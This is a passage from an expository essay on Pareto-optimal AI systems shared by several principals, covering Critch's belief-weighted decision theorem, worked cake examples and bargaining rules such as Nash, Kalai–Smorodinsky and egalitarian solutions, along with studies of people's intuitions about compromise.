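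The formula looks like Harsanyi's, but its two expectations use different probabilities, so the machine cannot just add the utility functions. Critch combined the two expectations with an imaginary coin that lands on Alice's side with probability $w_1$ and on Bob's with probability $w_2$. The machine never observes the result. If the coin lands on Alice's side, the world works as she believes and the machine's goal is her utility function. If it lands on Bob's side, his beliefs and utility function apply. A policy's expected utility in this combined problem equals the weighted sum above. A Pareto optimal policy for two people is therefore an optimal policy for a single POMDP, and existing results about single POMDPs apply to it.

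In particular, the machine can learn about the coin. If it observes something that Alice thought likely and Bob thought unlikely, Bayes' rule tells it that the coin probably landed on Alice's side. The probability of each side is proportional to the original weight times the probability that this principal gave to the observations so far. This leads to the theorem. After a history $h_i$ of observations $o_{\le i}$ and earlier actions $a_{<i}$, a Pareto optimal machine chooses the action α, possibly at random, that maximises

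$$w_1P_1(o_{\le i}\mid a_{<i})\,E_1[U_1\mid h_i,\alpha]+w_2P_2(o_{\le i}\mid a_{<i})\,E_2[U_2\mid h_i,\alpha]$$

The expectations assume the machine will follow the same rule at every later step, so one computes the policy backwards from the last step. Each principal's expected utility uses that principal's own beliefs, and its weight depends on how well those beliefs predicted the observations. The probabilities take the machine's actions as given, so nobody gains priority by guessing what the machine will do. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, $P_1$ and $P_2$ are always equal, so the weights keep their original ratio and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's formula. The result extends to more than two principals.

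Critch suggested a psychological use for the coin, which is a mathematical device. A mind that worked this way would treat "how does the world work?" and "what should I want?" as one question, and observations would change its answer to both. He thought this might be why some people feel they can discover moral truths by looking at the world.

### The cake example

Alice and Bob are about to receive a cake, and their robot will decide who gets it. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red and 10% sure that it will be green, while Bob's probabilities are the other way round. With equal initial weights of 0.5, a red cake changes the weights to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Bob. The robot then compares these scores:

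| Decision | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Score if the cake is red | Score if the cake is green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | 30 | 0 | **13.5** | 1.5 |
| Half each | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| All to Bob | 0 | 30 | 1.5 | **13.5** |

Alice gets the whole cake if it is red, and Bob gets it if it is green. Before the cake arrives, each is 90% confident of getting it, so each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this policy, compared with 20 from an even split. In effect, they are betting on the colour, as people do when they stake $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959, a fact that otherwise makes no difference to them.

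No machine with fixed weights can reproduce the bet. Suppose Alice's weight is *r* and Bob's is 1 − *r*, whatever the colour. Once the robot has seen the cake, giving it all to Alice scores 30*r*, sharing it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − *r*). The robot therefore always gives Alice everything if *r* is above 2/3, always gives Bob everything if *r* is below 1/3, and always shares the cake if *r* is in between. If *r* is exactly 2/3, sharing ties with giving Alice everything, and the robot could use the colour to break the tie, for example by giving Alice the whole cake if it is red and half if it is green. She would then expect 29, but Bob only 18. Whatever the weights and however the robot breaks ties, at least one of the two expects no more than 20.

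### How fast the weights move

The weights can become very unequal if the machine keeps observing things on which the principals disagree. In an invented extension of the example, a new cake arrives every day, and Alice and Bob treat the colours as independent draws with the same probabilities as before. Each red cake multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 9, and each green cake divides it by 9. If the weights start equal, the ratio is $9^k$ to 1 after *k* red cakes in a row, or 729 to 1 after three.

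The ratio grows so quickly because Bob never learns. Suppose instead that both believe all the cakes come from one bakery that makes only one colour, and disagree, 90% to 10%, about which colour it is. Both learn the colour from the first red cake, and the ratio stays at 9 to 1. More generally, if Bob's prior is a mixture that gives Alice's full model of the world a probability of at least one tenth, the ratio can never exceed ten times its starting value.

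But the open-mindedness has to be towards exactly the right hypothesis. Suppose Alice starts out convinced that 90% of cakes are red, which is true, while Bob treats every percentage from 0 to 100 as equally likely. After ten cakes, nine of them red, the ratio is about 4 to 1 in Alice's favour. After 100 cakes with 90 red it is about 13 to 1, and after 1,000 with 900 red about 42 to 1. By then Bob predicts almost as well as Alice, but he keeps losing ground slowly and never recovers what he lost while learning.

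### A test on a frozen lake

These papers report only one experiment on the theorem, and it is small. Desai and colleagues used FrozenLake, a simulated grid on which an agent moves north, south, east or west towards a goal, and gave the grid two goals. The first principal wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes every move works as intended. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ice is slippery, so that one move in five takes the agent to a wrong neighbouring square.

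In a world without slipping, the agent first set out for goal 2. Each successful move slightly lowered the second principal's relative weight, because that principal had given it a probability of only 0.8. After eight successes in a row, the ratio of the first principal's weight to the second's had grown by a factor of 1/0.8⁸, or about 6, and the agent turned and went to goal 1. On slippery ice, the same agent's first move went wrong. The first principal had considered this impossible, so that principal's weight fell to zero at once and the agent headed for goal 2.

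The researchers also estimated what the losing side would expect at each point on the agent's path, by running 100 simulations from that point in the loser's own version of the world and averaging the rewards. The second principal's expectations stayed high until the agent turned and then dropped sharply. The first principal knew after a single slip that the agent would never come to goal 1.

The agent behaved as the theorem predicts, but the researchers had built it to follow the theorem, so this confirms little more than that the program worked. In reports published by NIPS (2018), the reviewers raised several doubts. One asked for more experiments, in environments where the agent cannot see everything, because in FrozenLake it can see exactly where it is. Another called the paper "conceptually genius" but doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, since they often prefer a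 fair arrangement to an efficient one that favours somebody else. The same reviewer thought people may be unable or unwilling to state their beliefs precisely enough. A third objected to the name "reinforcement learning" because the agent computes its policy from models it already has instead of learning from rewards during trials.

A principal can gain by misreporting her beliefs under this method, although this last reviewer also praised it for removing the motive to cheat, on the grounds that a principal gains from supplying a model that predicts well. In the cake example, suppose that Alice pretends to think both colours equally likely. With the original equal weights and Bob's honest report, the robot now gives her the whole cake if it is red and half if it is green. By her real beliefs, she expects 29 from this, compared with 27 if she is honest.

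Computation is another obstacle. Working backwards from the last step still requires considering every possible history, and each cake doubles the number of histories. Some problems have shortcuts. With independent cakes, for instance, only the difference between the numbers of red and green cakes matters. But in a general POMDP the machine must track a probability for every hidden state, so Desai and colleagues solved even their small grid approximately, using a method that finds good actions for a sample of possible beliefs, 331 in this case. The hidden coin adds little computation, because the combined problem has only as many states as the two separate problems together.

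Critch described a deeper version of the same difficulty to Filan. Perfect Bayesian reasoning would take infinite computation, so neither people nor computers do it. They can change their minds by thinking longer, without observing anything new. The theorem doesn't account for this, which Critch called a major shortcoming.

### Syndicates and markets

Economists had described bets of this kind long before 2017. Pratt and Zeckhauser credit Robert Wilson, among others, with the theory of *syndicates*, groups whose members must agree on a risky financial decision and share the proceeds. Wilson's main paper on them appeared in 1968. The geometric argument above applies here too. For each state of the world *s*, an efficient contract between two members divides the money so as to maximise

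$$w_1p_1(s)u_1(x_1)+w_2p_2(s)u_2(x_2)$$

where $p_1(s)$ and $p_2(s)$ are the probabilities the members give to that state and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are their payments. Other things equal, each member receives more in the states that she thought likelier than her partner did. This is Critch's rule for a single observation.

Much of the work on syndicates is about when such a group acts like one individual. Wilson's main result concerned linear contracts, which pay each member a fixed sum plus a fixed share of the total. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983), in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, corrected it by showing that these contracts are sufficient but not necessary when the members' beliefs differ. *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy*, an early paper on decisions over time from the 1960s, finds a Pareto optimal sequence of dividends for a syndicate in an easily solved special case,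 with formulas that combine the members' probabilities and their attitudes to risk.

The closest parallel is *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, in which Blume and Easley (2006) studied who still has anything left to consume after people with different beliefs have traded for a long time. In any Pareto optimal allocation, this depends only on people's beliefs and how patient they are. All else equal, people who learn by Bayes' rule and whose prior includes the truth have an advantage. Among them, the outcome depends on how many parameters they have to learn, as it did for Bob when he began with no idea how often cakes are red. The result depends on *complete markets*, in which people can trade on every possible event. In incomplete markets it can fail, and people with poor forecasts may survive. A Pareto optimal machine behaves like a complete market because it makes every bet that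 both principals would welcome.

Earlier work had already found that efficient agreements contain bets and that accurate forecasters end up with more. The 2017 papers extended the result to any finite decision problem in which one machine acts for several principals, including problems where its actions affect what happens and what it sees. They also gave the machine a rule to follow step by step. Critch told Filan that the only special thing about the theorem was "bothering to think about it". He supposed that nobody had done so because people who study sequential decisions rarely meet people who study disagreement. The work on dividends and on markets suggests that economists had come closer than he thought.

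### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Alice and Bob both prefer the bet to an even split because each thinks the other is wrong. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin used the term *spurious unanimity* for cases like this, where people agree on what they prefer but for conflicting reasons. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, illustrates it with two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident.

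Mongin argued in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997) that such an agreement gives a planner no reason to act on it. A preference does not justify anything by itself. If everybody wants a bridge, they may all have overlooked its effect on regional trade, so a planner also has to look at their reasons. When these conflict, the planner cannot accept all of them. The argument does not require anyone to be irrational, since Alice and Bob may each hold consistent beliefs and be able to defend them.

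Mongin aimed his criticism at a planner who decides on other people's behalf, and he distinguished what people prefer from what they decide. A unanimous decision has some authority because the people concerned made it. If Alice and Bob understand the bet and agree to it, their decision has that authority, which greatly weakens Mongin's objection. The objection is much stronger against a system that infers people's beliefs from data and then bets for them, because those people never decided to bet. A virtual democracy might do this if it learned people's forecasts along with their preferences.

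Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, turned the worry into a test. One option passes as better than another if it meets two conditions:

- Everyone whom the change affects prefers it, by their own beliefs.
- There is at least one set of probabilities that would make all of them prefer it if they shared it.

In one example, Agnes wants to found a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. She thinks it has a 90% chance of success but does not want to risk her own money. Barry puts the chance at only 30% but is willing to invest in return for half the profit. This deal passes the test because it shares a risk and both would accept it at either probability. A bet on next year's oil price fails because the two sides would not make it if they agreed on the odds.

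The cake bet fails too, because no shared probability makes both people prefer it to half a cake each. If *p* is the probability of a red cake, Alice prefers the bet only if 30*p* is more than 20, so *p* must be above 2/3, and Bob prefers it only if 30(1 − *p*) is more than 20, so *p* must be below 1/3. Gilboa and colleagues prove that an option fails their second condition exactly when some weighted average of the people's utilities is no higher under that option than under the alternative in any state of the world. Equal weights show this for the bet, which yields a total of 30 whatever the colour, while the even split yields 40.

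This test is easy for software to compute, and its second condition does not require people's real beliefs, which the NIPS reviewers expected to be hard to obtain. But its result depends on which states of the world the designers include. Suppose somebody adds a clause to the bet that gives Alice and Bob a whole cake each if two arrive. Under the even split, they would still share one cake and leave the other in its box. Both consider a second cake impossible, so the clause does not change how either of them values the bet. Yet if they shared a belief that two cakes were likely, both would prefer the bet, so it now passes the test. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and advise care in defining the states. Other economists count only probabilities between those the people actually hold, which prevents this problem but requires knowing their beliefs.

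A stricter approach uses one forecast for everyone instead of serving each person by her own. Gilboa and colleagues report that Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) applied the Pareto condition only to choices where everyone agrees on the probabilities. The planner must then use an average of everyone's probabilities and a weighted sum of their utilities. A robot that did this would put the chance of a red cake at 50% and, with equal weights, share the cake whatever its colour. It would still learn from what it saw, but its observations would never change the weights it gave Alice and Bob.

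Earlier theorems showed that when people's beliefs differ, a planner with a single set of probabilities and a single utility function over outcomes cannot in general respect every unanimous preference. Critch's machine respects unanimous preferences by giving up the single utility function. How much it values giving Alice the cake depends on which side the imaginary coin probably landed on.

### Fairness against cooperation

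Critch told Filan that his theorem was partly a negative result, and said of applying it, "I don't think that's how you should do things". His main worry was that somebody would simply run the formula. Everyone would gladly sign up because the policy looks good by their own beliefs, and those whose beliefs were wrong would later find that the machine hardly served them. He gave the example of agreeing to use the podcast's recording software for the interview because he believed it was safe. If it then leaked his neighbours' conversations, he would have lost a bet he did not know he was making, and a machine that runs for years could settle such bets every second.

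Better forecasts do not obviously entitle anyone to more. People have good reason to trust the predictions of someone who knows more about the world, but that knowledge does not make the person's interests matter more than theirs. The rule also rewards only predictions of the machine's observations, which may be unimportant. In the 2018 version of the cake example, Alice and Bob disagree about the tint that the robot's sensors will give the cake, so Bob can get no cake because he misjudged a camera's colour balance.

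Filan pointed out that society already has institutions that reward accurate beliefs, such as the stock market, and that they seem stable. People who know little about companies can also protect themselves by buying a share of the whole market. Critch, who had worked in finance, replied that there have been revolts against the stock market, such as Occupy Wall Street, the protest movement that spoke for "the 99%". He thought that markets do some good but concentrate resources in the hands of those who can afford the best predictions. Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) address this problem in *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, where they propose a way to judge when it is better to restrict trade between people whose beliefs differ.

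Critch still cares how attractive a policy looks in advance, because people won't cooperate if they don't like it. Nobody knows exactly how good each side's best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA) is, so a plan that could be improved for one side without making the other worse off may needlessly fall below somebody's BATNA, and the deal fails. With very powerful AI systems, he fears a failed deal could lead to conflict between companies over technical standards, or war between countries.

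Overconfidence makes this argument stronger. Suppose that Alice and Bob will fight over the cake if they reach no agreement. The winner takes all of it, each is 80% sure of winning, and fighting lowers each one's payoff by 2. Each then expects 0.8 × 30 − 2 = 22 from a fight, so both refuse an even split, which is worth only 20, but accept the bet on the colour, which each values at 27. The bet now passes the test of Gilboa and colleagues, because the alternative is a fight. If Alice and Bob thought the fight and the colour were each 50–50, they would each expect 13 from fighting and 15 from betting. An even split would give each of them 20, but neither will accept it while so sure of winning.

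The example suggests that such bets are worth their unfairness when the alternative is a fight. If Alice and Bob would otherwise settle for half a cake each, the bet only adds risk and, on the scale used here, lowers the total by 10. If their optimism would otherwise lead them to fight, the bet divides the cake no more unequally than the fight would and avoids the damage. Critch did not claim to know the right balance. He wanted fairness to constrain the policy, and he hoped that principals would share what they know before agreeing on one, because beliefs, unlike preferences, can improve through conversation.

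### When the loser wants to renegotiate

Losing a bet under a Pareto optimal policy puts the loser at a disadvantage in later decisions, because the weights carry over from one decision to the next, whereas an ordinary bet ends once the loser has paid. In the invented example of daily cakes, Bob still believes that each new cake has a 90% chance of being green.

| Red cakes so far | Alice's weight to Bob's | Bob's share if the next cake is green | What Bob expects from the next cake |
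|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | All | 27 |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | Half | 18 |
| 2 | 81 to 1 | None | 0 |
| 3 | 729 to 1 | None | 0 |

After two red cakes, Bob expects nothing from the next one even if his prediction comes true. He would be tempted to leave if he could get anything by leaving, and he can truthfully say that he would never accept these terms today. Alice can reply, also truthfully, that he accepted them last week, when he stood to gain as much as she did. The theorem does not settle their dispute, because it assumes that the machine will follow the policy to the end. Desai and colleagues ran their simulations of the losing side because they thought that losers might be tempted to end the cooperation.

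The prospect of a walkout also affects the original agreement. If Alice knows that Bob will leave after two red cakes, she cannot count on the cakes she was to receive after that, so the policy is worth less to her than calculated. The same holds for Bob. They may do better with a policy that is not quite Pareto optimal but gives both of them a reason to stay.

In this example, such a policy lowers each person's expected share only slightly. Over three cakes, each of them expects about 84 in advance from the Pareto optimal policy and 60 from sharing every cake. If the robot instead resets the weights to equal before each cake, so that every bet stands alone, each expects 27 per cake, or 81 in all. Bob may lose three times in a row, but he still expects 27 from the next cake and has no reason to leave before it arrives. The totals for betting with and without resets are close because a single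 bet already gives each person 27 out of a possible 30, so carrying the weights over can add little. A reset could reduce the expected shares much more when the machine's early observations matter more for its later decisions. Even with resets, once the robot has seen a red cake, Bob, who is standing next to it, would still rather have half.

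## Bargaining rules that pick one agreement

Critch's theorem describes how a jointly owned system should shift its weights as observations come in, but it holds for any starting weights. If Alice starts with all the weight, the robot gives her every cake, and that policy is also Pareto optimal. She and Bob still have to settle on one policy. Bargaining theory has several rules for this, and all of them take as input what each side expects if there is no deal.

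### What the weights leave open

The robot can give a cake to Alice, give it to Bob or split it, and its choice can depend on the cake's colour, so there are nine policies, not counting lotteries. Five of them are corners of the *Pareto frontier*, the set of Pareto optimal outcomes. The expected utilities below assume, as before, that Alice is 90% sure the cake is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green.

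| If the cake is red | If the cake is green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| Half each | All to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| All to Alice | Half each | 29 | 18 |
| All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 |

Lotteries between neighbouring corners give the points on the straight lines between them. The rest of the example is invented. Suppose that without a deal Alice has leftovers worth 10 to her, and Bob has a bakery's offer worth 24 to him. These are their BATNAs. Alice will refuse the policy that gives Bob every cake. Bob will refuse the last two policies in the table, and also an even split of every cake, which is worth only 20 to him.

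Weights alone do not rule out such policies, which is why BATNA dominance is on Critch's list of open problems. If Alice's weight is 9/11 and Bob's is 2/11, every point on the line from (27, 27) to (29, 18) has a weighted total of 27, so the robot may choose any of them. Bob gets at least 24 only on the third of the line nearest (27, 27).

The flat stretches also cause his targeting problem. Suppose Alice and Bob want (25.25, 27.39), which lies on the line from (18, 29) to (27, 27). The robot can choose that point only if the weights are 2/11 for Alice and 9/11 for Bob, but with those weights every point on the line ties. If Alice's weight is slightly higher, the robot chooses (27, 27), and if it is slightly lower, the robot chooses (18, 29).

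The robot can solve this with a lottery, drawing a random number before it sees the cake. With probability 29/36 (about 81%), it carries out the original bet on the colour. Otherwise, it splits the cake if it is red and gives Bob the whole cake if it is green. Alice then expects 29/36 × 27 + 7/36 × 18 = 25.25, and Bob expects 29/36 × 27 + 7/36 × 29 = 27.39. The draw matters only if the cake is red, because Bob gets a green cake either way. The robot has to store the probability as well as the weights, and Alice needs some way to check that the draw was not rigged.

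Critch suggested a different fix, which is to adjust the principals' utility functions slightly so that the frontier curves and each pair of weights picks out a single point. He did not specify the adjustment. It would have to reward something besides outcomes, such as randomness in the policy itself, because lotteries between a finite number of policies always produce a frontier of straight lines, whatever values the outcomes are given.

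### Nash's product rule

The point (25.25, 27.39) is the one that the best-known bargaining rule selects. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who are equally skilled at bargaining and know each other's preferences. His rule picks the feasible agreement with the largest product of gains,

$$(u_A-d_A)(u_B-d_B)$$

where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the two expected utilities and $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the BATNAs. Neither gain may be negative, which takes care of BATNA dominance. Nash derived the rule from four conditions, which Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, restates in modern form. One is Pareto optimality, and the others are:

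- *Symmetry*: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both get the same.
- *Scale invariance*: a change in the unit or the zero point of someone's utilities does not change the agreement.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: if some options turn out to be unavailable but the chosen agreement is not among them, it stands. (Arrow's condition of the same name is a different one.)

To prove that only the product rule meets all four conditions, Nash rescaled both utility functions so that the BATNAs are at (0, 0) and the feasible point with the largest product is at (1, 1). No feasible point can have utilities that add up to more than 2, because a lottery with a small chance of such a point and otherwise (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric set bounded by the line on which the utilities add up to 2. Symmetry and Pareto optimality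 make (1, 1) the solution for the larger set. Removing the extra options leaves (1, 1) available, so the last condition makes it the solution for the original set too.

Scale invariance removes the problem with Harsanyi's sum. If someone multiplies Tom's utilities by ten, every product becomes ten times as large and the rule still picks the same agreement. This works because the rule never compares the two people's gains, but that also means it cannot favour whoever needs the deal more.

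The product rule also gives a bargainer a worse deal if they are more averse to risk. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate the tariff *t* that the country will charge on EU goods during its accession, and both get a utility of 0 if they fail to agree. If the EU's utility is 1 − *t* and the country's is *t*, the product rule sets the tariff at 1/2. If the country is more averse to risk, with a utility of √*t*, the tariff falls to 1/3. Kıbrıs credits Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler with the general result that a bargainer gains when the other side becomes more risk-averse.

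Nash restricted his paper to cases where neither side can affect the other without consent. Bob's bakery fits, but a state that may race or attack does not, because each side's BATNA then depends on what the other would do. The product rule has also drawn criticism for using only utilities, a feature Kıbrıs calls welfarism. Bob would therefore get the same share if his 24 came from a threat to steal the cake.

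### Two rivals and what they give up

A more technical complaint led to the main alternative. Suppose Ruth and Tom have BATNAs of 0 and can choose among (0, 10), (7.5, 7.5), (10, 0) and lotteries between them, with Ruth's utility first. The product rule picks (7.5, 7.5). The robot then receives an update that adds the option (10, 7). For any positive utility Ruth might get, the most Tom can get is now higher. But the product rule now picks (10, 7), so the improvement lowers Tom's utility from 7.5 to 7.

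Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, characterised a rule that avoids this. In place of independence of irrelevant alternatives it satisfies *individual monotonicity*, which forbids outcomes like Tom's. Let $a_A$ be the most that Alice could get from any agreement that leaves Bob no worse off than his BATNA, and let $a_B$ be the corresponding figure for Bob. The rule picks the best agreement at which both receive the same fraction of their largest possible gain:

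$$\frac{u_A-d_A}{a_A-d_A}=\frac{u_B-d_B}{a_B-d_B}$$

After the update, this gives Ruth and Tom about 7.7 each. In the cake example, Alice could get at most 27.67 and Bob at most 29.44. The rule picks about (22.78, 27.94), which gives each of them 72% of their largest possible gain.

The drawback is that unchosen options can change the result. Suppose somebody forbids any agreement that gives Bob more than 28. The agreement at (22.78, 27.94) is still available, but Bob's largest possible gain has shrunk, so the rule now picks about (25.11, 27.42). The product rule's choice would not change.

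The *egalitarian solution* picks the best agreement with equal gains, $u_A-d_A=u_B-d_B$, or more generally maximises the smallest gain. It satisfies independence and monotonicity but not scale invariance. For Alice and Bob it picks about (15.16, 29.16), a gain of 5.16 each. If Bob had reported the same preferences in numbers ten times as large, equalising the reported gains would leave him with only 25.73 on the old scale. Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, therefore define equal compensation in utilities that someone has already made comparable between people.

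In the cake example, all these rules give the cake to Bob if it is green and differ only in what they do with it if it is red. The table includes the equally weighted sum for comparison.

| Rule | Alice | Bob | What happens to a red cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 27 | 27 | All to Alice |
| Nash | 25.25 | 27.39 | All to Alice (81%) or half each (19%) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 22.78 | 27.94 | All to Alice (53%) or half each (47%) |
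| Egalitarian | 15.16 | 29.16 | Half each (84%) or all to Bob (16%) |

Alice prefers the rules in the order of the table and Bob prefers them in the reverse order, so delegates built on different rules could also disagree about which rule to use. Each side would gain under any of the three bargaining rules by exaggerating its BATNA.

The choice seems easiest when the principals already accept a common scale, as companies dividing a profit may do with money. The egalitarian solution is then the strongest candidate. Without such a scale, monotonicity seems more valuable than independence for a jointly owned system that its developers keep improving, because a principal who would lose from an update has a reason to block it. That favours the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, at least for two principals.

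### Computing the agreement

For software, the product rule has the advantage that its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log(u_A-d_A)+\log(u_B-d_B)$$

This function is concave, and the feasible set is convex if lotteries are possible. Maximising a concave function over a convex set is a *convex program*. Any local maximum is also a global maximum, so standard search methods work well as long as the feasible set has a manageable description.

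Such a description may not be available for a robot that acts over many steps, because there are too many policies to list. But the product rule's choice also maximises a weighted sum, with weights inversely proportional to the gains. Alice gains 15.25 and Bob 3.39, so their weights are in the ratio 1/15.25 to 1/3.39, or 2 to 9, as earlier. A program can therefore approach the agreement by solving a series of single-agent problems. It might start from the bet at (27, 27), where the gains are 17 and 3, so the weights are 3 and 17. With these weights the policy at (18, 29) scores higher, so the program mixes in a little of it, recalculates the gains and repeats. It stops when no policy scores higher than the current mixture.

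Indivisible goods make the agreement harder to compute. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter nine objects without money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so handing it over lowers the total gain from 18 to 17 but raises the product of the gains from 14 × 4 = 56 to 12 × 5 = 60. A computer can check all 2⁹ = 512 ways to distribute nine objects, but each additional object doubles that number.

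No fast method is likely to exist for the general case. Suppose two people value every object identically and start with nothing. The most equal division then gives the largest product, so a program that always found it could also determine whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with the same total. This is the partition problem, which is NP-complete, and nobody has found an efficient general method for any NP-complete problem. Lotteries make the calculation easy again if the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its parts, because a 30% chance of getting the ball is then worth the same as 30% of the ball. The two people's expected gains will be fair, but one of them may still receive very little.

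Machine-learning researchers already use these rules as training objectives. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) presents the three solutions as different ways to combine several agents' rewards into one objective for reinforcement learning. The BATNA becomes the reward that an agent obtains if cooperation fails, which designers have to specify but usually leave implicit. In *multi-task learning*, where one network learns several tasks, each task can be treated as a bargainer over the next small change to the network. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) credits this idea to Navon and colleagues and applies it to merging parts of a model, with no change as the BATNA. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) instead lets the objectives compete until they reach an equilibrium, then maximises the product of the improvements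 over it. This work suggests that the product rule is practical for large systems, but it provides little evidence about whether principals would accept the result, because tasks can't reject an agreement.

### More than two principals

The product rule extends to any number of principals, with one factor for each. Kıbrıs also describes a weighted version, in which each person's gain has an exponent representing their bargaining power. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can be inefficient with three or more principals. Suppose Ruth and Tom compete for the robot's evenings, while Ruth's mother wants it only in the mornings, when nobody else needs it. If all three must get the same fraction of the most they could hope for, Ruth and Tom each get half the evenings, and Ruth's mother gets only half the mornings while the robot stands idle for the rest. Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic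 Maxmin Solution*, keeps the rule efficient by first making the smallest fraction as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on, which gives Ruth's mother all the mornings.

Coalitions are a deeper problem, because the three bargaining rules account for what each party could get alone but not for what a smaller group could get together. In an invented example, three companies can build a shared AI system worth 100, any two of them can build one worth 90, and a company alone gets nothing. Each has a BATNA of 0, so all three rules give each company 33.3. Any two companies then receive 66.7 between them, but could have 90 if they left out the third. No division of the 100 gives every pair at least 90. The three pairs' totals would have to add up to at least 270, but they add up to only 200 because each company belongs to two pairs. If a pair could build a system worth only 60, no pair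 would gain by leaving an equal split.

A bargaining rule based only on what each principal can get alone doesn't account for the risk that some of them could do better by making a separate agreement. Samet and Kalai's theory includes what each coalition can achieve and extends the egalitarian solution to such cases. But some bargaining problems have no division that is safe from every coalition, whichever rule is used.

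Fain, Goel and colleagues (2017), in *Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice*, regard bargaining among many people at once as impractical, partly because of coalitions, and propose a series of bargains between pairs. Each pair is drawn at random and negotiates with the previous decision as its disagreement point. Suppose the decision is a list of yes-or-no projects, and each person's dissatisfaction is the number of projects on which the outcome differs from her favourite list. Under the product rule, a project then goes ahead if it is on at least two of three lists: the two people's favourites and the previous decision.

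Under assumptions of this kind, long-run total dissatisfaction is on average at most about 1.208 times the lowest possible total. After nine rounds, which involve at most 20 people, it is already below 1.22 times the minimum, however large the population. A method that can only choose somebody's favourite list cannot guarantee better than twice the minimum. Honest reporting is also an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by lying if the others are honest. These results depend on how Fain and colleagues measure dissatisfaction, and for more general measures of distance their guarantee weakens to three times the minimum.

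The method might suit the university administrator in the paper's example, who wants to plan a campus renovation with students and staff. It would not suit states that share an AI system, because an agreement has to satisfy only the two people drawn, and no one else has a veto.

### Which compromises people prefer

Principals have to find the results of these rules acceptable, however attractive the conditions behind them are. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested whether people prefer compromises that maximize the sum or the product of utilities. Participants in the United States imagined a health department asking for their views on three proposals, each affecting three equally large groups, and chose the "best compromise". For example, one proposal cut the average cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and by $101 for each of the others, while another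 cut it by $51 for everyone. The first has the larger sum (203 against 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

Where the two rules disagreed, 54% of answers matched the product rule and 17% matched the sum rule when participants saw only numbers. With charts, 67% to 76% matched the product rule and 11% to 18% matched the sum rule. Even charts whose areas represented the sum strengthened the preference for the product.

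The result for numbers alone is weak evidence, because those participants also struggled when both rules recommended the same proposal. They picked it only 42% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. Participants may also have preferred the product's choice partly because they like equal outcomes. Moore and colleagues checked this with a formula that subtracts a penalty for inequality from the sum, and participants preferred the product's choice wherever the two differed. But for some sizes of the penalty, the formula and the product always recommended the same proposal in the scenarios tested, so the study cannot rule out that people reason with such a formula. Moore and colleagues also asked observers what looked like a good compromise, and someone with a stake in the outcome, such as Alice with 10 in hand and a chance of 27, might judge differently.

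Where the rules disagreed, GPT-4 favoured the product rule even more strongly than people did. In one set of scenarios where the rules agreed, however, it chose the proposal they recommended no more often than chance, except when its instructions described the steps of the product rule. Smaller models did worse. These models are all several generations old, so the results may not hold for current ones.

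The choice of rule often makes no difference. The two rules disagreed in about 17% of scenarios with random numbers, but less often in existing collections of moral and social judgements. They disagreed in 1,521 of 98,694 cases (about 1.5%) from Value Kaleidoscope and in 0.7% of cases from Moral Machine. A system that makes millions of decisions would still meet many cases where the rules disagree.

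### Real bargaining, simulated bargaining or precedent

Few everyday decisions justify a full negotiation. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, start from contractualism, the view that people with different values should act on what they would agree to under fair conditions. They propose that an AI system approximate such agreements by whichever method suits the case:

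- *Actual bargaining* brings the people concerned together, as a citizens' assembly does. It suits new situations with many parties that need a definite agreement.
- *Simulated bargaining* uses models of those people to predict what they would agree to.
- *Precedent* applies a rule or a decision from earlier cases and costs the least.

A town may ban noise after 10 pm because that is roughly what neighbours would agree to. If all the neighbours have agreed to a New Year's Eve party, a system that takes the rule's purpose into account can recommend an exception.

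Levine and colleagues suggest that the system choose the method *m* that maximises

$$E\left[\prod_i \Delta u_i(x_m)-C(m,x_m)\right]$$

Here $x_m$ is the arrangement the method leads to, $\Delta u_i$ is person *i*'s gain over no cooperation, and *C* measures the resources used for computing, storing information and asking people. A method that uses more resources is worthwhile if it raises the expected product by more than it raises *C*.

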